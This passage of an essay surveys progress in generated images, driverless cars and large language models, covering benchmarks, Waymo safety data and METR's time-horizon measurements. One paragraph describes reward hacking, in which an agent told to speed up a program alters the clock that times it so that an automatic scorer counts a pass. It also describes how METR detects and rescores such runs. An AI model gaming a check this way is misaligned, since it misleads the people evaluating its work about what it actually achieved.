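In these results, detection does not simply get harder as models improve. The highest percentage is for the newest models in the table, while participants in *Seeing is not always believing* (2023) were right only 61% of the time about much older ones. The choice of pictures probably explains more of the variation than the year does. Kamali and colleagues found that generated pictures were harder to detect when people had selected them and when viewers had less time to look. The public has also had time to learn what generated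 pictures usually look like.

Players in Microsoft's game scored 62%, but they would have scored about 68% by answering "AI" every time, because about two-thirds of the pictures they saw were generated. The published counts imply that players were right about 59% of the time on real photographs. The three pictures that misled players most often were all real, including an oddly lit photograph of American soldiers in Afghanistan.

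People were already no better than chance at telling real faces from those made by adversarial networks. In one experiment reviewed in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, 315 participants were right 48% of the time. Those networks produced random faces, however, and users couldn't describe the person they wanted. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, participants recognised only 20% of ChatGPT's made-to-order faces as synthetic. That is hard to reconcile with the 85% for ChatGPT and Imagen portraits, unless the details of the pictures and the task matter a great deal.

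It seems that since about 2025, people have been able to generate pictures from text that most viewers can't reliably tell from photographs, if they pick out the best results. Unselected pictures don't yet pass for photographs as reliably.

### Counting, position and written text in 2026

The usual test of whether a picture matches its prompt is GenEval, which uses short prompts asking for a few objects with given colours, numbers and positions. The best scores rose from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90. Models have become much better at positioning objects. On left-right and above-below prompts, *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports scores of 0.34 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 0.85 for its own model, though its model still scored only 0.78 on counting.

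GenEval is now saturated, and mistakes by its automatic grader further limit its usefulness. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that the grader had failed and passed 190 of them. GPT-5.5 can also make mistakes, but a grader error rate anywhere near this high would hide most of the remaining differences between systems.

Image models have much more room to improve on harder tests. In *Everything in Its Place* (2026), a benchmark of spatial relations, Google's Nano Banana scored 61.7 out of 100 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 scored 60.5. Nano Banana's scores on the ten kinds of question ranged from about 32 to 82.

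The hardest prompts are in *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026). Its 801 tasks include a compass needle that must point at the setting sun, and 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. The grading program draws boxes or lines on the picture to locate the relevant objects, then counts or measures them. If it can't locate them, it sets the task aside. Under the strict rule, a picture scores only if it meets every hard condition.

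| System | Written text | Quantity and precision | Spatial and 3D | All nine categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 41.5 | 17.1 | 11.2 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 30.4 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 14.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompt rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.2 | 24.3 | 12.5 | 33.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 65.4 | 40.8 | 26.7 | 40.5 |

Hu and colleagues chose these prompts because they are hard, so the best image model's score of 23.9 doesn't mean that it fails three-quarters of ordinary requests. The written-text tasks, for instance, require far more than a legible sign, such as 12 rhyming lines with a set ending. Still, the scores give Marcus some support, because a patient person with paper and a ruler could do many of these tasks.

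The last two rows suggest that part of the difficulty is working out what to draw. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, can choose suitable values for the dice and write them into the prompt, so that the image model only has to draw them. This rewriting raised the score on such tasks from 6.5 to 55.8 but didn't help with spatial relations. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) reports that planning the picture first and choosing among several attempts similarly raised the score on GenEval2, GenEval's replacement, from 31.7 to 52.6 with the same image generator.

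GPT-6 Astra did best by writing a program that placed each object explicitly, rather than generating the image directly. WordsEye also placed objects explicitly, but it looked them up in a library, while GPT-6 Astra could write code for new ones. The results were less attractive than the image models' pictures.

### The dates for images

WordsEye, in 2001, can reasonably be counted as the first demonstration of making images from open-ended descriptions, though Coyne and Sproat cite a narrower language-driven system from 1984. In 2015, alignDRAW was the first demonstration of a system that learned to draw from captions. Several thousand people had tried WordsEye on the web by 2010, but routine use of text-to-image systems began in 2022, when Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 became available to the public. That was 21 years after WordsEye and seven years after alignDRAW.

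The date of human parity depends on whether the test is realism or accuracy. In Pavão's 2025 test with 165 people, selected pictures came close to passing as photographs, 24 years after WordsEye and ten years after alignDRAW. GPT-4o drew Alexander's five scenes correctly the same year. Image models still failed most of the time in October 2026 on prompts as demanding as GenOlympiad's.

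## Driverless cars

Computers were steering vehicles on roads in the 1980s, but the public couldn't hail a car with nobody at the wheel until 2020. People often attribute the delay to the fact that a car gets only one attempt at each junction, where a mistake can kill someone, whereas a person using an image model can ask for ten pictures and keep the best.

### Across America in 1995

In July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan called NavLab 5. According to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2015), the van steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles (98%). Its program located the road ahead in video images and steered to stay on it, while the researchers worked the throttle and brake (Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, *Navlab 5*). Later that year a German test car controlled both its speed and its steering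 for more than 1,600 km, and reached 180 km/h on a clear stretch of Autobahn (Dyna-Vision, *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*).

Pomerleau recalled in 2015 that his group had expected fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years. By then the 20 years had passed, and he thought commercial vehicles were still five or ten years away.

The car-parts maker Delphi repeated the feat in 2015 with an Audi that drove itself for 99% of a 3,400-mile trip from San Francisco to New York. The small rise from NavLab 5's 98% twenty years earlier may understate the progress, because these percentages don't show how often a person had to step in. Fox Business' *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip* mentions two interventions, one at roadworks and one when the car wouldn't move into a busy lane. If there were no others, the car averaged 1,700 miles per intervention. It also controlled its own speed, which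 NavLab 5 didn't.

### From desert races to paying passengers

DARPA abandoned its self-driving land vehicle in 1987 and later offered a prize for a driverless race through the desert. No car finished in 2004, and five finished in 2005. Google began its self-driving project, now called Waymo, in 2009. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that he had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014 and thought the technology was very close.

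Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports that it was giving 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, and projects that it would probably reach a million a week by early 2026 if growth continued at that rate. In March 2026, Waymo was giving 500,000 paid rides a week in ten cities, according to a company announcement reported in Liberal.gr's *Waymo*.

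*Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the service had reached 14 cities by September. California alone had about 357,000 driverless rides a week that month, though nearly half of Waymo's miles there carried no passenger, according to state regulator data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo is still far smaller than Uber, which completed about 13.5 billion trips in 2025. At its March rate, Waymo would complete 26 million trips a year, about one for every 500 of Uber's.

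### Crash rates

Waymo publishes its crash record, which covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table shows crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

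The human rates come from police records for the same areas, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo also adjusts the human rate for injury crashes upwards, because about 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

The last row depends on very few events. Waymo's cars had about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A fleet with a true average of nearly nine could have had only three by chance, but even nine would be some 85% below the human figure. The count may rise, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. Three crashes are far too few for a separate comparison of deaths.

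These are the company's own figures, but there are some outside checks on them. Federal rules require Waymo to report the crashes, and anyone can download the data. In 2025 Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that applied the same method to 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than among human drivers, eWeek reports.

By 2025, Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. The comparison also leaves out freeways and covers only cities without appreciable snow. Waymo reached this point 30 years after NavLab 5, or 39 years after a 1986 Carnegie Mellon truck that Karpathy counts among the first demonstrations. Routine use began in 2020, 25 or 34 years after the same starting points,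 though only for passengers in part of one metropolitan area.

### Mapped streets and remote helpers

Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, and analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) raise this as a limitation of the safety data. Success in 14 cities therefore doesn't mean that a car could cope with an arbitrary road elsewhere.

The cars also need three groups of people, according to *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has founded several robot companies. Customer agents talk to passengers, remote staff instruct cars in situations the software can't handle, and gig workers go out to close doors that passengers have left open. The remote staff don't steer in real time, but they might tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left instead of right. Waymo doesn't publish how often remote staff help,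 and Brooks can only report a belief that it's every few miles. Karpathy also suspects that there is more human help than passengers realise, but he told Patel that he didn't know the details of Waymo's system.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how this arrangement can fail. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service, according to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). Even if the average rate of requests is manageable, the whole fleet may need help at once.

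Waymo has also had to retreat in places. In May 2026 it stopped driving on freeways after several safety incidents, Brooks reports.

### The march of nines

Karpathy explains the long wait as a "march of nines". Suppose a car has probability *p* of completing any given mile without a failure. On average it will then go

$$\frac{1}{1-p}\text{ miles}$$

between failures. The last column of the table applies this to a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, roughly Waymo's scale when it had driven about 170 million miles in total.

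| Success per mile | Miles between failures | Failures per week |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 400,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 40,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 400 |
| 99.999% | 100,000 | 40 |
| 99.9999% | 1,000,000 | 4 |

Patel estimates that human drivers make one mistake every 400,000 miles, or about every seven years, a success rate of 99.99975% per mile. Waymo reports a similar rate of injury crashes for human drivers, one every 265,000 miles, and one every 1.5 million miles for its own cars.

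Demonstrations can't reveal these differences. A car that succeeds on 99% of miles has a 90% chance of completing a ten-mile demonstration perfectly, although it would fail thousands of times more often than a person. Karpathy's perfect ride in 2014 could have come from either a nearly finished product or one that needed another decade of work.

He also claims that every nine takes about the same amount of work. He bases this on experience, but there are good reasons to expect something like it. Engineers fix the common failures first, and the remaining ones are rarer and more varied. Brooks describes a Waymo that repeatedly tried to squeeze past a delivery truck outside his house while a nine-foot load stuck out of the back. Brooks stood in the road to keep the car away. Fixing that fault would remove only a tiny share of all failures, and there are many others like it.

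Testing gets harder too. To be 95% confident that a car fails less than once in *N* miles, a company needs about 3*N* miles without any failure, because

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{3N}\approx e^{-3}\approx 0.05$$

Each extra nine of reliability therefore requires ten times as many test miles. Bigger fleets and simulation can supply some of them, so the effort may grow less than tenfold, but it won't necessarily stay constant.

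Karpathy guesses that Tesla gained two or three nines of reliability in his five years there. At that pace, the failure rate would fall tenfold about every two years, but getting from 90% to Patel's figure for human drivers takes another 4.6 nines, which would still take 8 to 12 years.

### Missed dates and Brooks's scorecard

Industry executives expected driverless cars much sooner. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those has come true, even late.

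Companies have continued to miss their targets. In October 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that its robotaxi service in Austin would grow from its original 30 cars to 500 that year. By November Tesla planned only to double the fleet. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first company to run a regular service in central San Francisco. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and closed it down a year later.

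Brooks made his own dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed them every January since. Most give a year before which something won't happen. He predicted that driverless taxis wouldn't operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and he declared the prediction correct in summer 2026, before the deadline. That seems safe, since Waymo would have to expand from 14 cities to 50 by the end of 2027 for him to be wrong.

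His clearest mistake was predicting that a driverless taxi service with pick-up and drop-off anywhere within part of a major city would arrive no earlier than 2032. In his January 2025 review, he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years before that date. He added that people had expected cars without humans in the loop, which is a fair description of what companies promised in 2018. But he now accepts remote helpers when he judges the 50-city prediction, and by that standard the 2032 date was wrong. His date of 2021 for a more restricted taxi service was arguably wrong too, because Waymo opened in Phoenix in 2020.

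Brooks was also sometimes too optimistic. He expected some major city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, but now says this forecast is in grave danger.

His record is much better than the executives', but "no earlier than" forecasts are easier to get right, because they are correct even if the event happens decades after the given date or never. His scorecard is good evidence that large-scale deployment takes longer than companies announce, but weaker evidence of how much longer.

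### Karpathy's decade

In the October 2025 interview, Karpathy applied the lesson of driving to AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps. He wanted an agent that could work like an employee or an intern. He said existing ones couldn't, because they lacked intelligence, couldn't use a computer well and didn't remember what people told them. He thought fixing all this would take about a decade.

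Karpathy called his estimate of a decade an intuition, based on some 15 years of watching other people's predictions, and said that driving had shaped many of his intuitions. He didn't calculate it from the history of driving, which alone would allow very different estimates. Waymo's public service came about six years after his perfect ride and 34 years after the truck of 1986. He still doesn't consider self-driving finished, since by that he means a world where people no longer need a driving licence.

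Two months later he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" (Business Today, 2025). In February 2026 he said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post that Willison reproduced. His example was a video-analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes and that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier (The Decoder, *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*).

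Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, calls this a complete reversal, which goes a little too far. In October Karpathy had already called the agents extremely impressive and said he used them daily. He had also excluded casual programming from the march of nines, and a weekend dashboard is a project where a bug does little harm. Both later remarks were about programming, so they don't replace his estimate for AGI. They do count against his sense of pace, because much of what he thought would take years came within weeks.

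### Errors that can be retried

Programming mistakes are often easier to catch in time than driving mistakes. A programmer can test an agent's code before anyone depends on it, and have the agent try again if the test fails. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time, and at least one of seven more than 99% of the time. Extra computing time would then provide the 99% reliability that took years of engineering to reach in a car.

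Attempts aren't independent, though. Wiblin reports a rule of thumb from METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Among tasks that a model completes half the time overall, it always succeeds at about a third, sometimes succeeds at a third and never succeeds at the rest. Suppose the middle group has a 50% chance on each attempt. Three attempts then raise the overall success rate from 50% to only 62.5%, and more attempts can't raise it above 67%.

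Retrying also requires a reliable way to check the result. Programming is unusually well suited to this because code often passes or fails a test within seconds, and Wiblin cites this quick feedback as a reason training has improved coding so fast. People may not learn for months that a hiring decision or a business plan was wrong.

Some software errors can't be undone. Karpathy gave the example of a security flaw that exposes millions of people's Social Security numbers, and argued that the possible harm from software has almost no upper limit. Patel added that an agent constantly producing code would do seven years of human work very quickly. If a thousand copies worked at human speed, and each made one serious mistake every seven years like Patel's human driver, together they would make one about every two and a half days.

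Karpathy accepted that software should spread faster than cars, since another copy of a program costs far less than another vehicle. He was less convinced by Patel's suggestion that language models already have the perception and common sense that driving researchers spent years building. He thinks the models still have many gaps.

The comparison with driving is therefore strongest for work that a system must do unsupervised and in which mistakes have serious consequences. It is much weaker where a person or a test can catch mistakes before they do harm. Programmers, for example, already rely on agents with a failure rate that would be far too high for a driverless taxi. The history of driverless cars is thus better evidence that it will be a long time before machines can replace people in every job than that it will be a long time before they do a large share of the work.

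## Large language models

A large language model (LLM) is a language model with billions of weights, trained on a large share of the available text. Deep Blue could only play chess and a robotaxi can only drive, but an LLM can attempt almost any task that someone can describe in words, including many its makers never considered. The history of LLMs is therefore more relevant to AGI than the history of any single-purpose machine.

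### From GPT-1 to GPT-4

OpenAI's first GPT model, from June 2018, was a transformer with 117 million weights that learned to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books. OpenAI then trained copies of it on labelled examples of particular tasks and beat the best earlier systems on 9 of 12. During pretraining, before it had seen any labelled examples, the model also got better at telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and this smaller result turned out to matter more. OpenAI tested this by putting the word "very" after a review and checking whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability of coming next.

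OpenAI dropped the task-specific training for GPT-2, which it announced in February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion weights and learned from 8 million web pages. To get a summary, the researchers typed "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after an article and let the model continue. The summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. GPT-2 could also translate a little French, badly, even though OpenAI had tried to remove foreign-language pages from the training text.

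GPT-3, announced in May 2020, had 175 billion weights and almost the same design as GPT-2. When users put a few worked examples into the prompt, the model could continue the pattern without any change to its weights. Given examples of addition, it got every two-digit sum right, 80% of three-digit sums and 9% of five-digit ones. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit sums and found only 17, so memorised answers can't explain the result. But the low score on five-digit sums suggests that the model hadn't learned a reliable method.

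GPT-4 followed in March 2023. It accepted pictures as well as text, and OpenAI trained it on human preferences, as it had done for summaries. OpenAI had not built it to practise law, but reported that it scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam for American lawyers, where its predecessor had scored around the 10th. Eric Martínez later pointed out that the comparison group included many people retaking the exam after failing it, and put GPT-4 below the 69th percentile, though still with a passing score.

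### Reasoning models and agents

The method changed again in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful chains of steps more likely. The right answer to an equation is much harder to fake than a high score from a reward model, so developers can take this training further than they could with summaries. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school mathematicians, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the first attempt and o1 solved 74%.

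In July 2025, general-purpose reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, working in ordinary language. A year earlier, DeepMind had reached silver-medal standard with two purpose-built programs, but people had to translate the problems into formal notation first.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) attributes much of the recent progress to techniques that developers apply after pretraining, and to letting models use more computing power on each answer. Data that OpenAI published in November 2026 point the same way. They show the log-perplexity of its models after pretraining alone, which measures how badly the models predict text. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4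 had been almost three years earlier. Pretraining improved again from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a large gain by GPT-6.2. OpenAI used only a small amount of text for the test, and changes in how the models split text into tokens may distort the comparison.

Developers soon turned reasoning models into agents that use tools such as a code editor. Wiblin dates the breakthrough to Claude Opus 4.5, from the AI company Anthropic, in late 2025. He notes that researchers had made no visible progress on continual learning, which many people had considered necessary for useful agents. His explanation is that the chance of a mistake at each step had fallen far enough. Suppose a task has *n* steps and each fails with probability ε. Then

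$$P(\text{success})=(1-\varepsilon)^n,\qquad n_{50\%}\approx\frac{0.69}{\varepsilon}$$

An agent with a 1% error rate per step has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 0.5%, it has the same chance of finishing a 138-step task. Each halving of the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can finish at the same odds, so steady gains in reliability can produce exponential growth in task length.

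In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software, though Anthropic said it hadn't trained the model specifically for this. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that by late November OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and Google had a strong new model called Gemini Neon. It also reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the hypothesis, and a claim this large needs independent confirmation before anyone bases a forecast on it.

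### How long hard benchmarks lasted

As models improved, researchers wrote harder benchmarks. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems. Humanity's Last Exam collects specialist questions from many subjects. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles, each with a different hidden rule. ARC-AGI-3 uses small games without instructions, and people can solve all of the games.

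| Benchmark | Launch | Best score at launch | Later high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | About 9% | 56.8%, Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Under 5% | 84.6%, Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.37% | 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

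The scores for Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2 are from before the newest models, so current models probably do better.

Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath Tier 4, declared it saturated after 14 months. The two FrontierMath scores come from different sets of problems, though. Tier 4 began with 50 problems, and in June 2026 Epoch AI replaced them with a corrected set of 43 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty problems may therefore have caused some of the early failures. Humanity's Last Exam shrank from 3,000 questions to 2,500, and the research group FutureHouse concluded in 2025 that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers.

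For ARC-AGI-3, the test set-up matters even more. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that the ARC Prize Foundation uses for every model. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The first figure is better for comparing models, while the second is closer to what a customer could get. Both are far above the 0.37% scored six months earlier.

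Researchers also design new benchmarks around whatever current models can't do, so the first scores are near zero and a rapid rise looks more dramatic than it should. Still, they were trying to make these tests last, and they mostly failed.

### METR's time horizon

A saturated benchmark can't measure how far a model's ability exceeds it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, avoids part of this problem by measuring a task's difficulty as the time skilled humans take to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

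According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors with about five years' experience on average do the tasks against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable time, it uses an estimate. Each model then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success *p* to the length of the task *t*:

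$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

The horizon is *h*. When *t* equals *h* the exponent is zero, so *p* is one half. The number β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the horizon for other success rates, such as 80%:

$$t_{80\%}=h\left(\tfrac14\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A two-hour horizon does not measure how long the model takes, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The table gives METR's estimates for some leading models, with 95% intervals where available.

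| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours (1.2–3.4) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours (2–8) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

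All but the last two figures come from a recalculation in January 2026, before METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks, so the last figure is a lower bound.

The growth rate depends on where the series starts. In its January recalculation, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At these rates the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year, respectively. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled 7.7 times in 35 months, or once every four and a half months. Most recent summaries, including Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), use a doubling time of four months.

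### Extending the line

Many people extend this trend to estimate when AI will be able to do very long tasks. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, and a month is about 167. Starting from the 12 hours of February 2026, the number of doublings needed is

$$\log_2\frac{167}{12}\approx3.8\qquad\qquad\log_2\frac{2000}{12}\approx7.4$$

| Task length | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
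|---|---|---|---|
| One work month | January 2027 | May 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| One work year | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

An estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, provides a rough check on these dates. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports Todd's estimate that the best available models could handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours in autumn 2026. If the estimate is for a 50% success rate, it falls between the 29 hours that seven-month doubling predicts for early November and the 57 hours that four-month doubling predicts. But Todd inferred his figure from an index of benchmark scores, and nobody had timed people on enough tasks of that length to test it.

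A time horizon of a month or a year does not define AGI. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a model that could do a year's programming might still be unable to run a hospital ward. METR also requires a long task to be a coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour problems are not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. Hardly any jobs consist of year-long tasks in this sense, so a system might do most office work well before its horizon reached a year. A system with a year-long horizon might also fail at short tasks that depend on knowing the customer.

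### What is weak about the measurement

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. No task takes more than 30 hours, so extrapolating from 12 hours to a work month goes far beyond the data.

A few tasks can also change the result a lot. In its March analysis, METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon without the tasks published online, and it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning problems at which the model was unusually good. Anthropic said it hadn't trained the model on them. Starting from the lower figure delays the dates in the table by two to five months, depending on the doubling time. When METR changed its set of tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and an early GPT-4's fell by 35%, although the models were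 the same.

METR finds that its estimates of task length are often wrong by a factor of up to four. Because of these errors, the longest estimates are more likely to be too high. Correcting for this might lower the best models' time horizons by 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a more basic problem. He estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the growth since GPT-4 comes from crossing this easy stretch, but not all of it. The horizon also rose sixfold between o3 and Opus 4.6, which are both beyond that stretch, doubling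 in under four months on average.

The choice of a 50% success rate makes a bigger difference. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a little over an hour, about a tenth of its 50% horizon. If every step of a task carried the same risk of failure, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The much larger gap suggests that models fail on particular kinds of task. If the ratio stays at a tenth, requiring 80% success adds 3.3 doublings, which at four months each moves the work-month date from May 2027 to mid-2028.

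METR also has to decide how to score runs in which an agent cheats. An agent told to make a program faster might alter the clock that times it, and an automatic scorer would count this as a pass. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to find such "reward hacks", and then rescores the runs. Because there are so few long tasks, the scoring of a few suspicious runs can noticeably change a leading model's time horizon.

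### From benchmark tasks to real work

METR's contractors are new to each problem. Wiblin notes that someone who already knew the software might need as little as a tenth of the time for some tasks, which would also cut the horizon to a tenth. The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other areas, including driving and using a computer, but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

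*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) extended METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on work that required judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

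Better evidence comes from real tasks inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its coding agents complete research tasks on their own.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could handle at these low success rates more than doubled in seven months. This is fast, but an agent that succeeds on 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours has a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, while the benchmark trend suggests tens of hours. Agents were also better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. The tasks may also have changed, since researchers probably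 give harder ones to better agents.

Naam argues from these figures that the famous charts are badly misleading. After allowing for vague or impossible requests, he puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A constant 33-fold gap would delay each forecast date by only five doublings, or about 20 months at four months each. His more important claim is that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart implies. Five months of data from one company aren't enough to settle that, especially when the tasks may be changing. If he is right, the doubling time for dependable work is well over four months, and the extrapolated dates are too early as estimates of when AI could replace a worker.

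### AI that speeds up AI research

The trend could also steepen, because the work agents do best is a large part of AI research. Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of the company's code. But as Wiblin points out, coding takes up less of researchers' time as agents take it over, so Claude's share of the code could approach 100% while other work still limited the pace of research.

The strongest evidence of a faster pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95%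 interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it, and saw no major bottleneck ahead.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks the result implies an enormous increase in researchers' output. The argument in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, has two steps. Capability grows through more training compute and through better methods. If compute supplied between a third and a half of the old growth and hasn't sped up, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. With some allowance for uncertainty, she uses 2 to 3 times. Better methods in turn require both labour *L* and computing power for experiments *C*. If the two matter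 equally,

$$\text{progress in methods}\propto\sqrt{L\,C}$$

so a two- to threefold gain with the same *C* needs 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Because good ideas get harder to find, she guesses that the figure is now about ten. If the extra capability speeds up research again, the process could compound, and she says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Anthropic's staff told METR in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's ten. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the trial is a good reason not to count the 12 as independent confirmation of Cotra's figure.

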